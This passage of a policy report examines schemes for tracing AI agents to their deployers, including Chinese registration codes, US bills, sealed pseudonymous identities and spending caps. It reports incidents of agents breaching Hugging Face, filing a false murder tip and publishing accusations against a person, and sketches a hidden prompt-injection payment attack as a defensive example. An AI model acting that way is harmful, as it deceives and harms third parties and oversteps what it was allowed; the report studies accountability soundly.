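The main difference from the web signatures described earlier is that the provider verifies the owner before issuing a registration. Suspension also gives the authorities an option short of a lawsuit. If an agent starts defrauding people, the registration provider can suspend it while somebody investigates, and agents that follow the standard should then refuse to deal with it.

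A code's usefulness to a victim depends on what the applicant has to prove. The ministry describes verifying the agent, but not which documents a deployer must show or whether the file must name the deployer at all. A policy that three government bodies issued in May, which Geopolitechs translates in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, proposes to explore registration platforms that would hold information on an agent's developer, "deployment methods", interfaces and compliance certificates. That list doesn't include the deployer's identity. Officials may well intend to record it too, since the same policy calls for traceable behaviour in important uses, but a victim could search a registry that holds everything on the list and still learn only who built the agent.

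Companies may ignore the series for now, because the "Z" in GB/Z marks it as a guiding technical document. The identity-code standard, however, will probably become mandatory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies and standards bodies, reports that the Standardization Administration plans to recruit organisations for pilots and make the standard mandatory once it has enough experience from them. SESEC gives no date, but warns that having a code could become a condition of operating in China.

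Issuing guidance first is a sensible way to build a registry. More than 70 companies helped write the series, and a company that adopts it gets agents that can work with other companies' agents. By the time registration becomes compulsory, many deployers may have registered for commercial reasons. But the scheme mainly governs how agents deal with each other and use outside tools. An agent that fills in a web form meant for humans may never have to provide its code.

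### Registration in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had breached Hugging Face. It is mainly a competition bill. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let consumers use any company's agent, not just the platform's own, to shop, post or manage accounts for them. In return, any company offering such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agent used this access.

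Senator Mark Warner wants registration to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The example is a reason to check the company that supplies an agent, but it gives little reason to check the customer who uses it.

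The Office of Senator Mark Warner's June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), does not require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. It would require the FTC to write rules ensuring that a request on a user's behalf is "verifiable", and perhaps CyberScoop had this in mind. But a platform can verify an authorisation without learning who gave it, as with the tokens described earlier.

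The introduced bill appears no stricter on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, describes the bill's four main components as the user's right to delegate, the platform's duty to cooperate, the agent's duties to its user, and registration for providers. None of these ties an agent to a human operator. In his July summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner promises a registry of trusted agents and a way for websites to see that an agent "has valid authorization", but no way to see who gave it.

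The draft does cover some individuals, because its definition of a provider includes a user who operates an agent on their own behalf. A hobbyist who set up OpenClaw at home and wanted it to use a platform's new interface would have to register personally. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Under China's scheme, the check comes before registration. Registering providers first, as Warner's draft allows, is easier on small companies, but a fraudulent provider might have months of access before anyone examined its claims.

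The draft also gives little to a victim who is neither the user nor the platform. Agents would have to record their actions in real time, but the records would be for the user, who could see them on request and have them deleted. The complaints procedure is for users, platforms and agents. Someone in Shambaugh's position would have no right to the records and no obvious way to complain as a victim. Davis Wright Tremaine also point out that the introduced bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something nobody authorised.

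An agent could also avoid the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. These agents would have little reason to register unless the interface worked better than the browser, or platforms became good at spotting and blocking them. The interface also doesn't exist yet. According to Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the necessary privacy and security arrangements were not in place, which was probably why Warner had released only a draft.

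### Inventories in the Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House of Representatives on 9 September. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding and controlling the agents inside an organisation's systems. An organisation that followed the standards would keep a continuous inventory of its agents and verify who built and operates each one, with better evidence than "a vendor's word". It would also monitor the agents as they worked and be able to cut off their access at any time.

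According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, and NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations but mandatory for federal agencies. Companies bidding for federal contracts would come under pressure to comply, which might lead a good part of the software industry to adopt them.

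Gottheimer says the bill would let organisations know "exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. This seems right for agents that employees or suppliers have installed, but it is much less convincing for intruders. An inventory at Hugging Face would have shown that the agents in its systems in July didn't belong there, which its staff worked out anyway, but it would not have included OpenAI's name. The bill would create no central registry where Hugging Face could look up somebody else's agent. An inventory at OpenAI might have helped more, if it had led OpenAI to notice sooner what its test agents were doing.

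Neither bill is law. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that S. 5051 went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. Axios observed in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress. If Congress doesn't pass the two bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

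### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages, one of which was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) that the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case listed there.

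The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then searched the site's records and found it. Detection and reporting had taken more than two and a half months, and the police were angry about both the tip and the delay.

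If Anthropic had registered the agent and the form had been able to read its registration code, the site could have rejected the tip on arrival or stored it separately from tips sent by humans. This would help a tip line, which may want to protect the anonymity of human witnesses but has no reason to do the same for software. In this case, the spam filter had almost the same effect.

The code would also have identified Anthropic in seconds if anyone had looked it up, but nobody at the police department had seen the tip. Registration shortens the time between noticing a harm and finding the deployer. In Philadelphia, the whole delay came before the police noticed anything, and by then they already had the deployer's name.

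A registry could have shortened the delay only with an extra rule, such as one requiring the site to notify an agent's registered contact whenever it rejected a submission. Anthropic might then have received an automatic message on 18 July, though somebody would still have had to read it. Lawmakers could also require deployers to report such incidents within a fixed number of days. That rule would address the police's complaint more directly, and it would apply to Anthropic with or without a registry.

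Registration would have mattered more if the filter had failed. Detectives might have spent days on a plausible tip, perhaps contacting the victim's family, before they began to doubt it. With a code, they would have known from the start that software had written the tip and whom to call about it.

It isn't clear that any current proposal would have put a code on that tip. Warner's bill would not have applied, because a local police site doesn't have 50 million customers and Claude was not acting for a consumer. NIST's standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act might have given Anthropic better logs of its own agents but would not have required the police site to ask for identification. Even a mandatory Chinese-style code might have gone unread, because the site offered a form for people and not a connection for agents.

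### Deployers who would have stayed silent

Anthropic told the police what had happened, and OpenAI told Hugging Face, so in both cases a registry would have identified a company that came forward anyway. It might have saved Hugging Face several days, which can matter a great deal during a break-in. But that benefit is small compared with the burden on harmless deployers of registering every agent in a country, and the risk that someone steals the records.

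A thief who orders laptops with a stolen card number will not register an agent under the right name. The case for compulsory registration therefore depends on deployers who would register honestly and then keep quiet when something went wrong. Vehicle registration works on the many drivers like this because they register before they have a reason to hide. A driver who flees after hitting a cyclist usually registered the car long before the crash, so the plate number is already on file.

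There are probably deployers like this. A small firm might set up a sales agent in good faith, discover that it has been spreading lies about a competitor, and quietly switch it off. It is harder to tell whether MJ Rathbun's operator is one of them. Someone running what they saw as an experiment in scientific software might well have filled in a registration form, particularly if GitHub had required one. But the operator habitually switched between model providers, which suggests some reluctance to register.

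Supporters would need to show that this middle group is large. They could do so by estimating the share of harmful incidents in which the deployer is still unknown after, say, a month, but had used a company that would have enforced registration. Neither Warner nor Gottheimer gives such an estimate in the published case for his bill. China's pilots could provide some evidence, but only if officials look beyond the organisations they recruit, because an organisation that agrees to test an identity system would probably have identified itself anyway.

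## The case for sealed identities that a legal order can open

If any victim can look up who deployed an agent, so can a stalker, a business rival or an advertiser. Many deployers would accept that a court could identify them but would not want every website their agent visits to know their names. A sealed identity would suit them because the registry would disclose their names only under set conditions, usually a court order.

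Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a proposal of this kind on 27 August. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit where Wu also works. The design came out of a workshop earlier that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators.

### The August 2026 proposal

An agent would link itself to a principal through a third-party registry. The registry would then issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that points to the principal without containing the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues compare this identifier to a number plate.

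The registry would also hold an "agent profile" for services that want to know more before they trust the agent. Its contents would vary by industry, but the standard ones would include the principal's identity, what the agent may do and on whose authority, and a "bill of materials" covering the agent's models, test results and provider. The profile could also describe the agent's goals.

The receiving service decides how much of an agent's identity to check. It can check nothing, confirm only that the agent has an identifier, or query particular parts of the agent's profile. A site that shows train times would probably check nothing, while a bank might want proof of authority before letting an agent move a large sum.

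A neutral third party could hold sensitive data in escrow, including the link between an agent's identifier and its principal. The third party would disclose all or part of the data only in response to due process of law after the agent had caused harm.

Privacy depends heavily on the escrow, but the proposal is a little unclear about it. It presents the escrow as an additional protection, but would also let services and third parties trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". The most natural reading is that a principal can choose to give a bank their name, while anyone without the principal's permission needs a legal order to get it. Without the escrow, the secrecy of the identity would depend on the registry's own policy for answering requests.

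Hadfield and colleagues write that the scheme "would not require new legislation or a new government body", because industry could begin by adopting existing and proposed standards. That seems right for getting started, since banks already hold their customers' names and produce them when a court orders it. But a voluntary scheme can't stop a shop from demanding the whole profile from every agent, and a customer in a hurry will probably agree. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, China bars platforms that authenticate users through the national identity service from demanding their plain identities.

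### From registration to unmasking

The proposal does not give a detailed procedure, but one might work like this. Suppose a nurse named Dana has an agent that reorders medicine from an online pharmacy and looks for jobs on a recruitment site.

1. Dana shows the registry a passport. The registry checks it and stores Dana's name with the agent's public key.
2. The registry creates one pseudonym for the pharmacy and another for the recruitment site. It also signs a credential confirming that the agent has a verified principal.
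3. When the agent visits either service, it presents the credential and the pseudonym for that service, and proves with its private key that they are its own. The service checks the registry's signature and stores the pseudonym with its record of the visit. Nobody looks up Dana's name.
4. One day the agent posts a false claim on the recruitment site that Dana's former manager stole from patients. The manager asks the site for the pseudonym attached to the post. The site may insist on a court order before it answers.
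5. The manager asks a court to make the registry identify the principal behind that pseudonym. If the court agrees, the registry discloses Dana's name. It has no reason to mention the pharmacy.

The last two steps work only if the site asked for a pseudonym and kept it. The proposal lets services choose not to ask, in which case there is no pseudonym to unmask. GitHub might well have let MJ Rathbun contribute code without an identifier, which would have left Shambaugh no better off.

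China has built a similar system, which *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes in detail. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person once, with a facial check. It then sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, another government body. The Center links the number to the agent's key and issues a credential stating that the agent has a verified principal. Each time the agent calls a service that requires proof of this, it generates a new proof from the credential, and the service keeps that proof.

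Neither the Center nor the ministry can link an agent to a name on its own. To identify who deployed an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to surrender the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to match that number to a name.

In July the system was in internal testing and was scheduled to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. The law did not require anyone to use it. Yifan He, the paper's first author, runs a company that owns part of the venture operating the platform. The paper is therefore an insider's account, though it is unusually frank about the system's weaknesses.

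### Two services, two pseudonyms

Pairwise pseudonyms come from systems that let people log in to one service with an identity from another. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow the identity provider to choose them at random or derive them with a keyed hash, for instance:

*p* = H(*k*, *u*, *s*)

Here *u* is the person's account, *s* the receiving service and *k* a secret key that only the provider knows. Suppose the formula produces 7F3A for Dana at the pharmacy and C91E at the recruitment site. If the two companies compared their records, or a data broker bought both sets, they would find no code in common. If both companies used the same identifier for her, they could discover that someone who takes a certain medicine is looking for a new job. Flanagan worries about this kind of correlation across parts of a person's life. A number plate doesn't prevent it, because every camera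 records the same plate.

But a pseudonym can't hide the other details the agent sends. NIST warns that services can still match people by their names, email addresses, phone numbers or street addresses. The pharmacy needs a delivery address and the recruitment site needs a CV, so Dana's two pseudonyms offer little protection once the agent places an order and submits an application. They would protect Dana better while the agent was searching or comparing prices.

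The Chinese system provides less protection against services that pool their records. Each agent uses the same public address everywhere, so the services could assemble a profile of everything it did. The profile would not include a name, but if an agent books one household's appointments, the bookings alone may reveal who its principal is.

The registry can link Dana's pseudonyms across services because it knows *u* and *k* and can calculate each one. If services contact the registry at every visit, it also accumulates a list of where and when the agent has been. Services can instead check a signed credential against the registry's public key, in which case the registry need not learn of the visit.

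In China, one person's agents share a reference number, so the State Information Center can link them in a single profile. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes that profile as "one compelled disclosure away from a name". Giving each agent its own number would prevent this linking, but would make it harder to cut off all of an offender's agents at once.

Services face a similar trade-off. If all of Dana's agents used the same pseudonym at the recruitment site, the site could ban Dana without learning who Dana was. If each new agent got a new pseudonym, Dana could return the day after a ban with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to cope with agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, but they let whoever builds the system choose between shared and new pseudonyms.

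### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A service sometimes needs to know part of an agent's or its principal's profile, but not all of it. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential prove one fact from it without revealing the others. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) specifies a method that is now a proposed IETF standard.

Suppose Dana's registry wants to issue a credential containing three facts: the agent has a verified principal, the principal's name is Dana, and the spending limit is $500. For each fact, the registry picks a random number called a salt and computes a hash:

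*d* = H(salt, label, value)

The registry signs the list of hashes and gives it to the agent, along with the facts and salts. To prove only that it has a verified principal, the agent sends the signed list, that one fact and its salt. The service checks the signature, recomputes the hash and finds it in the list. It can see the other two hashes but can't recover Dana's name from them. If the hashes were unsalted, the service could hash common names until one matched.

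As with delegation tokens, the registry can tie the credential to the agent's key, so that a stolen copy is useless without it.

Selective disclosure can also make an agent's pseudonyms linkable, because the registry's signature on a credential is the same every time the agent shows it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* criticises the EU's digital identity wallets because an issuer that saw a credential in use could recognise its own signature and link the visit to the user. Two services could likewise compare signatures and find that 7F3A and C91E are the same agent. The usual remedy is to issue a batch of credentials and use each one once, which is more of a burden for an agent that makes thousands of requests than for a person who shows an ID twice a week.

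### What existed in 2026

People can already use much of this technology. OpenID Connect, a common login standard, supports pairwise pseudonyms. According to SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, the number of people eligible for cryptographic credentials in a digital wallet grew from about 65 million in 2021 to more than 840 million. SpruceID sells digital identity systems to governments, and its figure counts everyone eligible for these credentials, whether or not they use them. Even so, a registry could probably verify many principals without building its own system for checking passports.

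Payment companies have gone furthest in adapting selective disclosure to agents. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced Verifiable Intent, a specification Mastercard developed with Google. It creates a tamper-resistant record of what a cardholder authorised an agent to buy, and shows each party only the details it needs. Mastercard published the specification and sample code in March and planned to build them into its payment service for agents within months. In April it contributed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, where two new working groups would develop common standards, PPC Land reported. A bank already knows who its cardholders are, so a person whose agent pays by card has something like a sealed identity, at least for purchases.

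Outside China, general registries for agents are mostly still proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the standards for credentials as mature but finds no issuer as widely trusted as Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, is on the web. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental internet draft last revised in October, outlines a federated registry that would give each agent a permanent identifier. That sounds more like a number plate than a pairwise pseudonym. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal framework that supports selective disclosure and ties agents' actions to humans. But it assumes there is no trusted intermediary between agents and humans, and a sealed identity needs one to hold the name.

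### Ordinary privacy and a way to sue

Supporters believe sealed identities would preserve ordinary privacy while still giving victims recourse. At the August workshop, Wayne Chang, the chief executive of SpruceID, proposed an "identity trust", a regulated intermediary such as a bank that holds the principal's name and discloses it only under legal process. He argued that a single platform holding every identity and record could see everything its customers' agents do. If agents instead show their principals' names everywhere, every service can track those people. If nobody records which principal is behind an agent, an investigation may end at an API key.

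*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* adds that monitoring agents, rating their reputations and restricting what they can do may all prevent harm, but still leave an injured person with no one to sue.

Sealed identities mainly give people privacy from companies. The same paper proposes using them where people have most to fear from companies, because companies never receive the names. If the state is the greater threat, it suggests that people are better off holding their own credentials and deciding what to reveal. It advises against using escrow at all where courts can't restrain the authority that unmasks people, but takes no position on whether this is the case in China.

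Sealed identities would burden victims, who could not look up a name themselves and would have to persuade the police or a court to act. For someone in Shambaugh's position, that might not be worth the trouble, so a careless deployer would be less likely to pay for the damage than under an open registry. Sealing could still allow more deployers to be identified overall if many who would refuse to publish their names agreed to deposit them. Supporters have not yet produced much evidence on whether they would.

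### Choices the proposal leaves open

Someone has to run the registry. SpruceID warns that a government agency that both issued credentials and ran the infrastructure would see every transaction, which is part of its case for banks and other independent intermediaries. China gave the job to two state bodies. A private operator would have less power over people but could be tempted to sell data about their agents.

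Chan and colleagues, including Hadfield, asked in 2025 who should be able to request an identity and under what conditions. They noted that losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. The August proposal's only answer is that disclosure should follow due process after an agent has caused harm. But the trial is often supposed to decide whether the agent caused harm, so when Dana's former manager asks a court for a name, the harm is still an allegation.

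A court therefore needs a standard of proof for opening the record. If a plausible complaint is enough, a company could file weak lawsuits just to find out who its critics are. If the court demands strong evidence, victims may be unable to provide it, because the person they are trying to identify probably holds the best evidence of what the agent was told to do. The Chinese system requires a valid legal instrument but has no technical means of refusing an improper one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that authorities may begin by tracing serious criminals and later extend the practice to civil disputes or minor infractions. Orders from foreign courts would complicate this further.

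With notice of the order, Dana could contest it before the registry complied, but a fraudster could use that time to wipe a server. A court might address this by first ordering the companies involved to preserve their records, and notifying the principal afterwards. The Chinese system sends no notice. Neither agency knows that its half of the answer led to a person, so only the legal authority could notify that person.

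A victim of fraud may take weeks to notice it, and a lawsuit can take years. The service's record of the pseudonym and the registry's record of the name must both last that long, even if the agent existed for less than a second. But the longer the registry keeps names, the more a thief can steal, and the proposal does not set a retention period.

It also doesn't name an auditor. With one registry, an outside body could inspect a single log of disclosures. China's two agencies may each log their own step, but no one can currently combine the logs into a complete trace, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the link. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* recommends an independent oversight body, regular reviews of the tracing powers and published statistics on their use, but the system includes none of these.

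Cryptographers have worked on this kind of arrangement for decades, and Kilian and Petrank called it "identity escrow" in 1998. The name fits because the sealed link is a secret held in escrow. If the registry derives its pseudonyms with a keyed hash, part of that secret is the key *k*, and anyone who copied it and the list of accounts could calculate every principal's pseudonym at every service. The case for sealed identities therefore depends on how many of the problems of key escrow would recur when a name is held in escrow.

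## The case for limiting actions instead of tracing people

A sealed identity hides the deployer's name from the services an agent visits, but somebody still has to collect it. Critics of tracing would rather not collect it for most purposes. They would limit what an agent can do on anyone's behalf and make companies pay for harm that their customers' agents cause. A fraud victim could then get the money back without learning who the fraudster was.

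### What an agent's requests give away

Companies already track people across the web, but an agent's requests can reveal a person's aims and constraints as well as the pages visited, as Flanagan's example of the flight to a secret job interview showed. They may also reveal which decisions the person is willing to delegate.

Flanagan's other examples are just as ordinary. An agent might help someone with a disability use websites, look for a new contract without current clients finding out, search for affordable housing, or work out whether its user can afford to retire. Suppose a freelance designer uses an agent for the first three, and every service sees the same agent identifier. An accessibility tool, a jobs board and a letting agency each know only one fact about the designer, but a data broker who buys their records can work out that the designer is disabled, about to leave a major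 client and short of money.

Pairwise pseudonyms would make such matching harder, but Flanagan is also concerned about everything else that services exchange to trust an agent. For instance, an unusual combination of permissions could single out a person almost as well as a code could.

Services also have commercial reasons to want this information. Flanagan observes that an agent challenges some business models when it compares prices and buys without its user seeing an advertisement. An airline that knew a traveller had to be in Denver by Thursday morning and could pay up to $600 would have little reason to offer a $400 seat, and the higher fare could make up for the lost advertising.

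Long delegation chains spread the principal's identity to more parties. One task may pass through a browsing service, two models and a payment tool. If each received that identity, the result would be what SpruceID calls a "distributed tracking mesh".

*Critique and Extension of the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more concerned about governments. It argues that to check whether each agent is safe, a body would need to see the agent's instructions and knowledge, which in a personal agent could include its user's illnesses and travel plans. The post therefore proposes restricting full IDs to business and government agents. A personal agent would have only a user ID and perhaps its model version, and a court could order disclosure of personal data if someone committed a crime. This is closer to a sealed identity than to no tracing, but it would keep detailed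 profiles of individuals out of their agents' IDs.

### Permission without a name

Access control determines which requests a computer system accepts. Engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which establishes whether the request is allowed. The two are easy to confuse because many systems check permission by looking up a user in a list. But a service can also check a permission without identifying who holds it, as a cinema checks a ticket.

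Suppose someone gives an agent a signed permission to spend up to $200 at a garden centre before Friday. The shop can accept an order of price *x* at time *t* if the signature is valid and

*s* + *x* ≤ $200 and *t* < Friday

where *s* is what the agent has already spent. The shop also needs to know that the agent holds the right key, that the user has not withdrawn the permission and that the payment will clear. It doesn't need the customer's name for any of this.

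The same reasoning applies to facts about a person. In SpruceID's example, an agent making an age-restricted purchase may have to prove only that its user is old enough. Applying for government benefits is a harder case because the agency must know whose benefits they are, but it doesn't need to know which other services the agent has used.

Flanagan lists four reasons to identify an agent: to settle liability, to serve it more efficiently, to keep out malicious requests and to protect commercial interests. Only liability clearly requires tracing the agent to a person. A service can send simpler data if it knows the client is software, and it can reject an order that exceeds the agent's permission without knowing who sent it.

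People often grant far more permissions than a task needs, which weakens permissions as a safeguard. SpruceID points out that a user who connects an app to Google Drive typically gives it access to the whole drive, when the task might need only one document. An attacker who hijacks an agent with such broad access can do a great deal of damage without exceeding the agent's permissions.

### Spending caps and second thoughts

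In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, advises public services and established businesses to limit agents' actions. Loosemore recommends that a service check any evidence an agent presents of who runs it and what its user allowed, and keep a record. Before any consequential action, the service should also apply its own safeguards, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

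Loosemore accepts identifiers, and the first check on an agent that declares itself is its operator's digital signature. The safeguards are needed because many agents won't declare themselves. An agent working in its user's own browser can look like an ordinary customer, so Loosemore advises treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

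Some evidence suggests that agents usually don't declare themselves. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate, the website received no verified information about the agent or its principal. Arkose decided which sessions were legitimate, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But if it is roughly right, a shop that turned away undeclared agents would lose nearly all the legitimate ones.

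To see how the safeguards work together, suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber $180 through a bank's website. The plumber's hacked web page contains hidden instructions for the agent to send $4,000 to a thief instead.

1. The customer's account has a cap of $300 a day for new payees. The bank blocks the payment, whether a human or an agent requested it.
2. Alternatively, the bank could ask the customer to approve the larger sum. It sends the payee's name and the amount to the customer's phone. A button on the same web page would be useless, because the agent could click it.
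3. A cleverer thief asks for $290, which is under the cap. The payment goes ahead, but the customer gets a receipt showing who received the money.
4. The bank holds payments to new payees for a day, so a customer who reads the receipt in time can cancel.

If the bank didn't hold the payment, the customer's loss would still have a ceiling:

loss ≤ *C* × *T*

where *C* is the daily cap and *T* the number of days until the customer notices and cuts the agent off. With a $300 cap and two days, the customer loses at most $600. A cap therefore works best with receipts that people actually read. The ceiling also applies to only one account. A thief who diverts the agents of 10,000 customers can take $2.9 million in a day at $290 each, and a bank would have to detect that by looking across accounts.

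Fortune (2026) describes how a shop could enforce such limits by checking a signed permission at the checkout. If the user prohibited buying, the shop stops the sale, even if the app has wider access to the account. An agent that hands work to another must include the same task reference, and the second agent must stay within the original limit. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider each keep tamper-evident records, and the user's receipt might read "buying was not authorized".

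Critics of tracing should acknowledge that these records also leave a trail. But a task reference that covers one shopping trip reveals much less than an identifier that an agent keeps for years.

Confirmation matters most for actions that can't be reversed. Fortune suggests it for bank transfers and the release of medical records. Once a stranger has read a diagnosis, the disclosure can't be undone the way a shoe purchase can. Requiring confirmation for every action would be a mistake, because people stop reading constant requests, as NIST warned about permissions.

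Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that this approach can work, but doesn't know whether it will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. A spending cap, for example, has no obvious equivalent for complaints. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them. Even if every homeowner authorised their own objection, the office would still have struggled with the total. Loosemore concedes that Know Your Agent won't deal with all of this.

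### What civil-liberties groups and cryptographers have said

Civil-liberties groups and cryptographers published little specifically about agent identifiers in 2025 and 2026. Both have argued about encryption for decades, but inferring their positions on agents from those arguments would be guesswork. The closest thing to a civil-liberties position is a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, against laws on "stealth crawlers".

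Stealth crawlers are automated tools that collect public web pages without disclosing who is using them. Noble (2026) defends them in *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, mainly because journalists and researchers need them. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own brands over better-rated competitors. Amazon could have blocked a crawler that announced where it came from, or shown it different results. Noble adds that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation.

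Noble was responding to a bill passed by the New York legislature that would ban crawling news websites without disclosing the operator and the purpose. The bill's definition of a stealth crawler includes AI agents, and penalties could reach $15,000 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. An agent that fetched a news article for one reader might therefore have to identify itself. A bill in Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would also require crawlers to identify themselves and disclose their purpose, according to the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee.

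The New York bill would also let publishers find out who is behind an unidentified crawler. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) reproduces part of a letter asking the governor to veto the bill. The signatories objected that publishers could obtain subpoenas "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". The sealed-identity proposal is much stricter because it requires an agent to have caused harm first.

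EFF wants lawmakers to address the harmful conduct, in this case crawling so aggressive that it overloads servers. A website can slow down a crawler that makes a thousand requests a second without knowing who runs it, which is the same idea as an action limit. But EFF's argument is about reading public pages, so we can't infer from it what EFF would think of an agent that empties a bank account or publishes accusations.

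The main technical objection to Estonia's proposed register of AI agents concerned security more than privacy. A government draft would let individuals register an "agent code", linked to them in a shared register, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need authentication and signatures about as strong as those of a national ID card, and that an agent with weaker security and broad authority from its users could lower overall security.

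Ansper's warning partly supports limiting actions, since narrower authority would reduce the damage, but Ansper also wanted stronger credentials. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November.

In *AI and Liability*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, though he does not discuss identifiers. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could easily identify the deployer because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website.

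### Making the provider pay

For agents whose deployers are harder to find, lawmakers could place duties and liability on the companies that develop the models or run the agents. These providers already have account records and usually have more money than their customers. Suppose a customer's agent defrauds a shop. The shop doesn't need the customer's name to be compensated. It shows the provider the order, which carries the provider's signature, and the provider pays. The provider then looks up the account and tries to recover the money from the customer.

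In the UK, when a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer, the victim's payment firm must in most cases reimburse the victim, up to £85,000. The firm that received the money bears half the cost. Both firms therefore have a reason to stop suspicious payments, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the police to find the fraudster. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could use this rule as a model for fraud involving agents.

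Provider liability could also make agents safer. In the earlier example, a business skipped a $300 test because victims would find the business only a quarter of the time. A well-known provider is much easier to find. If it had to pay for the damage, it could require its customers to run the test, or charge more to those who refused.

Victims would still need to trace an agent to a company. Request signing could make this possible without a register of individuals, but only for agents that sign their requests. A provider facing a large bill would presumably insist on proof that an agent had caused the incident. Stojan also reports a February survey by Arkose in which only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident that they could prove this.

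The law is moving towards holding humans or companies responsible, but it hasn't settled which ones. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't decide how those defendants should share the cost. In August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, comments that the hard part is working out which person. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

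A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, cites self-driving cars as a precedent. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the human occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle is autonomous enough. An article in Lawfare argues that users who can understand an agent's risks should be liable instead, because developers who had to pay for every misuse might withhold imperfect but useful tools. Both arguments could be right about different users. Someone who asks a shopping app for a toaster has about as much control as a passenger, while someone who connects several models to their own software and writes the instructions is more like the driver.

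Making providers liable would also weaken the privacy argument for doing so, because a company that must pay for its customers' misdeeds will want to check who they are and watch what their agents do. SpruceID warns that a platform with records of every user, agent and action becomes an attractive target for government access. Lawmakers could limit how long providers keep logs, but that would make it harder for providers to recover money from the customers responsible.

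### Victims who were never customers

Action limits mainly protect the agent's user and the services it deals with. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only somewhere to publish, not his money or permission. A site could limit how often a new account posts, but one post was enough. The site could also delete the post, but that would not remove copies or change the minds of people who had read it.

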